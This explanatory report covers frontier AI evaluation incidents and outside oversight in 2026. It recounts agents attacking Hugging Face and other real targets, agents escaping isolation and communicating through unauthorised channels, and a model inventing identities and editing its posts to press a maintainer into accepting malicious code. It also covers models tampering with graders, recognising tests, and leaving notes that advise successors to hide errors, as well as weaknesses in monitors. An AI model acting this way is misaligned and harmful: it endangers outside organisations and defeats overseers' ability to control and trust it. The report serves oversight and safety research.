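OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR. The two accounts agree on the main events. OpenAI says the main cause was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says the models communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems while running with reduced safeguards. According to METR, about 95% of the participating agents ran on that research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

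This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate inquiries would be, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and METR's work informed OpenAI's report. METR did not see that report before publication and did not try to verify its claims.

The accounts differ more in what they cover. METR agreed to answer seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning and collaboration, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's technical report starts earlier, in May, when agents communicated in unexpected ways. It shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

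An obvious warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, fixed the weakness it had found and replaced the affected system. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were again sending each other messages. The fix had not changed their incentive to look for other weaknesses.

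OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though not their conclusions. It probably affected the report's tone and emphasis more than its counts of agents and messages. This pressure is one reason to place evaluators inside companies permanently, so that their access doesn't depend on a new invitation after each incident.

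### Other incidents during tests

Several other organisations found that agents had attacked real targets during their evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

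In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

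Anthropic disclosed three incidents at the end of July. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a domain name with a fictional target, and accessed its data and credentials. In another, everyone involved believed that a piece of malicious code was contained, but it reached the public internet, where 15 systems downloaded it. In the third, an internal model failed to break into its assigned target and searched the internet for a different one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, WDEZ reports.

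Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found a similar problem with OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company unintentionally left internet access available in a few cases. CyberScoop reports that this led models to attack a real website they mistook for part of the test. Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

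These cases involved different failures. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, Irregular had done so by mistake, and OpenAI's agents obtained it themselves. Models that mistake a real website for a simulated one may need clearer boundaries and better isolation, but those measures would not be enough for agents that write down that a target is out of bounds and attack it anyway.

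### How a test can cause harm

The choices that make a capability test realistic also make an accident more likely or more serious. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people. Some of its prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent believed it had no legitimate way to succeed. The faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

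Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports critics' objection that AISI should not have allowed open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face attack. The dates partly support them, because OpenAI had identified its models as the attackers four days before the activity in AISI's runs began. AISI conceded that it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

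Other critics objected to calling the agents "rogue". The security expert Bruce Schneier compared them to a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't expect. The comparison suits an agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means, and AISI also says its agent acted to complete the task. It fits the agents on OpenAI's message board less well, because some of them gave up their own tasks to help others.

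AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it could resume most evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work, which changed three parts of AISI's practice:

| Area | Before the incident | After the changes |
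|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open access was standard on cyber ranges | Staff must justify access, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic afterwards | Dedicated monitoring follows each run and can flag or block actions |
| Test design | AISI partly relied on models' training to keep them within scope | Designers assume a model may exceed its scope, limit the possible damage, and check that the task is solvable |

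These changes deal with the causes AISI identified, but they may make tests less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool could achieve less in a test than a criminal would with the same model. AISI aims to keep the realism its tests need. A fair comparison with older results would have to allow for the difference in access.

### What incidents can and cannot reveal

Incidents can expose behaviour that is too rare for a normal test to find. If an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 10,000, a test with 122 independent runs has a 1.2% chance of including an attack, while a test with 50,000 has more than a 99% chance. OpenAI's evaluation was large enough to reveal uncommon behaviour, and the message board let one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, so an assessment that treated the agents as independent would have missed most of the danger.

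Incidents during tests provide evidence about the organisation as well as the model. The Hugging Face attack showed three things that a capability score does not measure: how OpenAI responded to a warning, how long its agents could work together unnoticed, and whether the company could reconstruct their actions afterwards.

An incident alone doesn't establish a rate of harm per use. METR knows that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI hasn't published its exact number of runs. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them would have taken part, and if it had launched 90,000, about 0.8%. Similarly, the research model's 95% share of the participants doesn't show that it was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol unless one also knows how many agents of each model had the chance.

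AISI did publish the number of runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rough rates are hard to interpret because the runs influenced one another. One agent left instructions and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort. The agents were working on a difficult hacking task with their classifiers switched off, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary customer's agent would act similarly.

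The causes also remain uncertain. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months. Researchers can partly make up for these gaps by turning an incident into a controlled test, as AISI did with its September simulations of supply-chain attacks. A simulation lets them vary one condition at a time and count every run, but it brings back the problem that the model may recognise the test.

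Publicly known incidents are also a selected sample, because someone has to notice an attack and disclose it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and AISI found its own incident because an agent's use of an anonymity network set off an alert. An agent that used ordinary traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should give a less biased count than waiting for alerts.

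### Consequences

Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to detect dangerous actions as they happen. OpenAI said it would review how outside organisations test its models, including when internet access is allowed and when a test must stop. AISI arranged for METR to review its incident independently, but in August they were still agreeing on the scope. The Australian government has since issued guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*.

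In its October guidance for developers, AISI concludes more broadly that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, so an assessment done only before release would not have covered it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents. That number depends on how the state counts, since the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or about 700, and AISI's evaluation as one, ten or 19. A lawsuit may still produce evidence that a voluntary investigation can't, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records, while METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to share.

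## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished version of a model (the final checkpoint), shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, set up a rogue deployment inside the company or try to poison its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. Third, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

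The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first two points. It came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and no test of that model could have shown that the company would restart its evaluations three days after the agents caused an outage. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But AISI had no such stake and came to a similar conclusion in October.

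### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down and committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a looser promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

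Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

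Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work with its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when they are important to an assessment. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing.

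Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it removed.

METR is the only evaluator with these rights so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access.

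SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. In October that partnership was still at an early stage, and Faculty had more limited rights than METR.

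### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task.

Apollo, which showed in 2024 that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the measures used to control them.

METR intends to carry out two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data. The second will test whether OpenAI's monitors recognise dangerous behaviour, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported in November that the scope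 of this assessment was still under discussion.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which testing the model alone can't show.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside check than the other three assessments do.

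Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It can see relevant code, training data and intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved and can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

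Apollo also needs an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, before it can publish information from a conversation with an employee. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo found the same gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the records were unavailable, Apollo could only report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

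The table compares these terms with what METR proposed in October, as described by NDTV and by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR's October proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | Ideally what an employee studying similar questions can see, including training code |
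| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged information and, usually, model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Evaluators can disclose the limits |
| Conversations with staff | Employees can share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Private interviews |
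| Publication | No company veto | Independent conclusions, but facts learned from staff need attestation or separate proof | Timely publication |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Evaluators can disclose redactions |

Anthropic's terms are fairly close to the proposals. OpenAI's differ from them most on conversations with staff, because OpenAI chooses who takes part and has to confirm what they said, which leaves the interviews with little privacy. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment of its training run would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

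### How Apollo would test four claims about a model

Apollo's assessment is a useful example of how an embedded evaluation works, because it starts from specific claims that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It focuses on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. To continue developing frontier AI safely, in Apollo's view, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

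1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

#### Training incentives

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. An assessor with the training records can therefore check whether training rewarded subversion. Suppose a model tampers with the program that checks its work in 50 of 1,000 attempts at one coding task. If those attempts average 0.9 and the honest ones 0.6, training has rewarded tampering, and the claim is false for that task. If the tampering attempts average 0.3 instead, training has discouraged it. Finding no tampering would support the claim only if the search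 was good enough to detect any that occurred.

Some evidence of bad incentives already exists. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. According to UA.News, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Those notes are a warning sign, but an assessor would still need to know whether attempts containing them received higher scores.

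#### Tests for subversion

One clear case of subversion in a test would be strong evidence against the second claim, once assessors had ruled out innocent explanations such as a misread instruction. Supporting the claim is harder because of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also reports that some models searched for the files that would be used to grade them.

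Access to intermediate checkpoints helps with this problem. If subversion becomes rarer during training while test recognition stays flat, the training has probably improved the model, but if recognition rises, the model may just have become better at spotting tests. Apollo Research (2026) also asks for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

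OpenAI words this claim slightly differently, saying that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion. Assessors can check that version more directly, but it is a weaker claim, because a model could pass every test and still have a propensity for subversion.

#### Internal use

A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but to support it, assessors need records of nearly everything the model did. Suppose a company has run its agents ten million times, and assessors read a random 10,000 of those runs without finding an attempt. Even if they would recognise every attempt, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 attempts across all ten million runs.

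The result also depends on what counts as subversion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to deceive a scorer rather than change their own training, but they had also escaped their isolation and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Assessors would need to decide whether such a case counts before looking at the records. Otherwise, they and the company could each choose the definition that suited them afterwards.

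#### Detectable reasoning

Automatic monitors could screen all ten million runs instead of a sample, but only if the model can't evade them. The evidence for the third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth.

Assessors can test how well monitors detect subversive reasoning by planting examples and counting how many the monitors catch, though examples written by a person may be easier to notice than real ones. Assessors can also look for actions that seem to require planning when the model's written reasoning contains no plan. OpenAI acknowledged in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that its results relied on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

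Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims. Both will include its methods, its limitations and the questions it could not assess.

### How close OpenAI's terms come to Altman's pledge

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

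OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement refers to the White House accord and not to that pledge. OpenAI may therefore have kept the weaker promise while retreating from the stronger one, though a pilot could still lead to broader access.

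The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Employees of a large company can't see everything either, but they can usually message a colleague without asking the company to approve the conversation. How much the restriction matters depends on what Apollo is investigating. It can study training incentives mainly from code, scores and transcripts, but it would need candid conversations much more to find out why staff had ignored a warning. Apollo itself said that one reason to embed evaluators is that a company's procedures are important.

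### A small team in a large company

Even with an employee's access, six people can't review everything a frontier developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that METR's team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own evaluations. He considers the access a real step forward but wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

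A small team can still find serious faults. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found that OpenAI's coding agents, called Codex, might be able to get around their security limits and do anything on a computer that the user could do.

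That is good evidence that two people can find problems in three weeks, but it gives little indication of how many they missed. The same limitation applies when a team of six reports finding nothing. AI agents can read far more records than people can, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A narrow scope, such as Apollo's four claims, makes it easier to be thorough but leaves other parts of the company unexamined.

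### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is probably that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms with them, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. A company could therefore select an evaluator it expects to be sympathetic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power, made worse by the lack of uniform rules.

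Evaluators that accept payment for risk assessments, which METR does not, face another possible conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

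Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet that standard, because a firm of its size can have a valuable partnership with Anthropic without depending on it. The open letter's rule suits the risk better, since a firm that doesn't depend on a client can still want to keep it happy.

Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it could still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which it works for and which might yet buy it.

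### Trade secrets and missing standards

The companies restrict access and publication mainly because evaluators could leak trade secrets. They also worry that an evaluator's staff could take information to a rival. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV, although Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

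These concerns are reasonable, because evaluators are much smaller organisations than the developers and are also targets for attackers. METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Using company computers and a separate team reduces the risk. The stricter arrangements in OpenAI's summer pilot also reduced it, as the company accompanied both researchers on site and their devices never left the building.

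But the secret information is often what matters for risk, as with the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted from METR's November review. Apollo Research argues that an independent evaluator can resolve this conflict by examining sensitive details and publishing only its conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator instead of checking the evidence, so the evaluator's independence would matter more.

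Evaluators have secrets too, particularly their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call the protection of both sides' information "mutual privacy". Embedded evaluation makes it harder for evaluators to protect their information, because they may have to prepare and run their tests on the developer's equipment.

OpenAI also says in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and to share what it learns. Outside assessment of frontier models is new, and four pilots with different terms could show which arrangements work. But METR had published detailed proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's footnote shows that it knew about them. The lack of an agreed standard explains why the terms vary, but not why OpenAI chose narrower ones than METR had asked for.

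### The first results

The summer pilot at OpenAI produced a 61-page internal report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The findings describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review.

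Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is therefore an improvement on the summer's terms. In November, Apollo did not say when its pilot would begin. If the pilot started right after the announcement, Apollo's four months at OpenAI would end in mid-March 2027.

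## What governments test and what the law requires in the United States and the European Union

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on terms that the companies agreed to. A government can compel a company to assess its models and show the results, and the European Union, California and New York each do this to some extent. The US federal government has a testing centre, CAISI, but relies on developers to cooperate.

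### CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret because a short benchmark run and a month of adversarial testing would each count as one evaluation.

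Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, as they do for AISI. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use secret knowledge of real attackers and targets. However, outsiders can't check the methods or results of a classified test.

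In June 2026, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and that the White House had made it take down its announcement of the May agreements.

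Some of the centre's work has still reached the public. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and in July the centre and AISI assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. None of these is an assessment of a leading American model, which outsiders would most need to check developers' own risk reports.

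DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale wants to know how much a model would help a novice, but DualChem, like earlier question-and-answer tests, scores only the model's answers.

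### A small part in large decisions

CAISI's influence on federal decisions seems to have been slight. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in these decisions. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But the outcome depended mainly on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

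Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. CAISI's tests may have influenced officials in ways that journalists couldn't see, so the episode is better evidence that CAISI has little authority than that its testing is poor. The episode does show that a government can restrict a model without basing the decision on its own evaluators' findings.

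The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Fall replaced him but resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently arranged for the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and prominence. AISI is also close to the head of its government, but it publishes many of its results, so outsiders would be more likely to notice if officials suppressed a finding.

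ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI became CAISSI in October, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It still makes voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

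It also continues to write guidance. In October, it published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. This addresses a real failure, since OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July before it had closed off the agents' other routes out.

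### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that led to the publication halt. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

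Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmarks and a threshold that the agencies set. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen their defences.

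The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The 30 days are a maximum, and the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the developer keeps training the model after that, the government will have tested a weaker version than customers receive, as ARC did with GPT-4.

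The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It covers only cyber abilities, so its definition would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but very good at weapons biology, or a misaligned model that was no better at hacking than its predecessors.

Officials finished the framework by the deadline, and the White House invited companies to discuss it on 4 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official confirmed the meeting but gave no details of the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House still had not published the framework by 10 September. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or disclose that a review took place (CBS News, *White House framework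 for testing AI models remains hidden*). Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process productive.

Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules of the process, such as how long a review lasts and what happens if the government finds a problem.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking, than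 of the companies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists eight company leaders, while other reports list only six companies and leave out Amazon and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to four measures:

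1. Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This is a sensible division of work, similar to how banks organise their own checks. But the four measures include no deadline, minimum frequency, testing standard or duty to publish. The government can't fine a company for ignoring them, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors could satisfy the third measure, although many safety researchers thought the agreements were too narrow.

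### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest rules for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

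Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks the model could cause in the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model adequately against cyberattack.

These duties are broad, so the detail comes from a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and Meta announced that month that it would not. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

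Under the code's safety chapter, a developer that has signed the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer builds scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares it with limits it set beforehand. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It generally has to update that report at least every six months for its most capable models, and it must review its whole framework every year.

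The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A signatory can do without them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The second exception matters a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

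AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers. However, the Act doesn't require the Commission to test every model before release, and the AI Office will mostly read developers' own assessments.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

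A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

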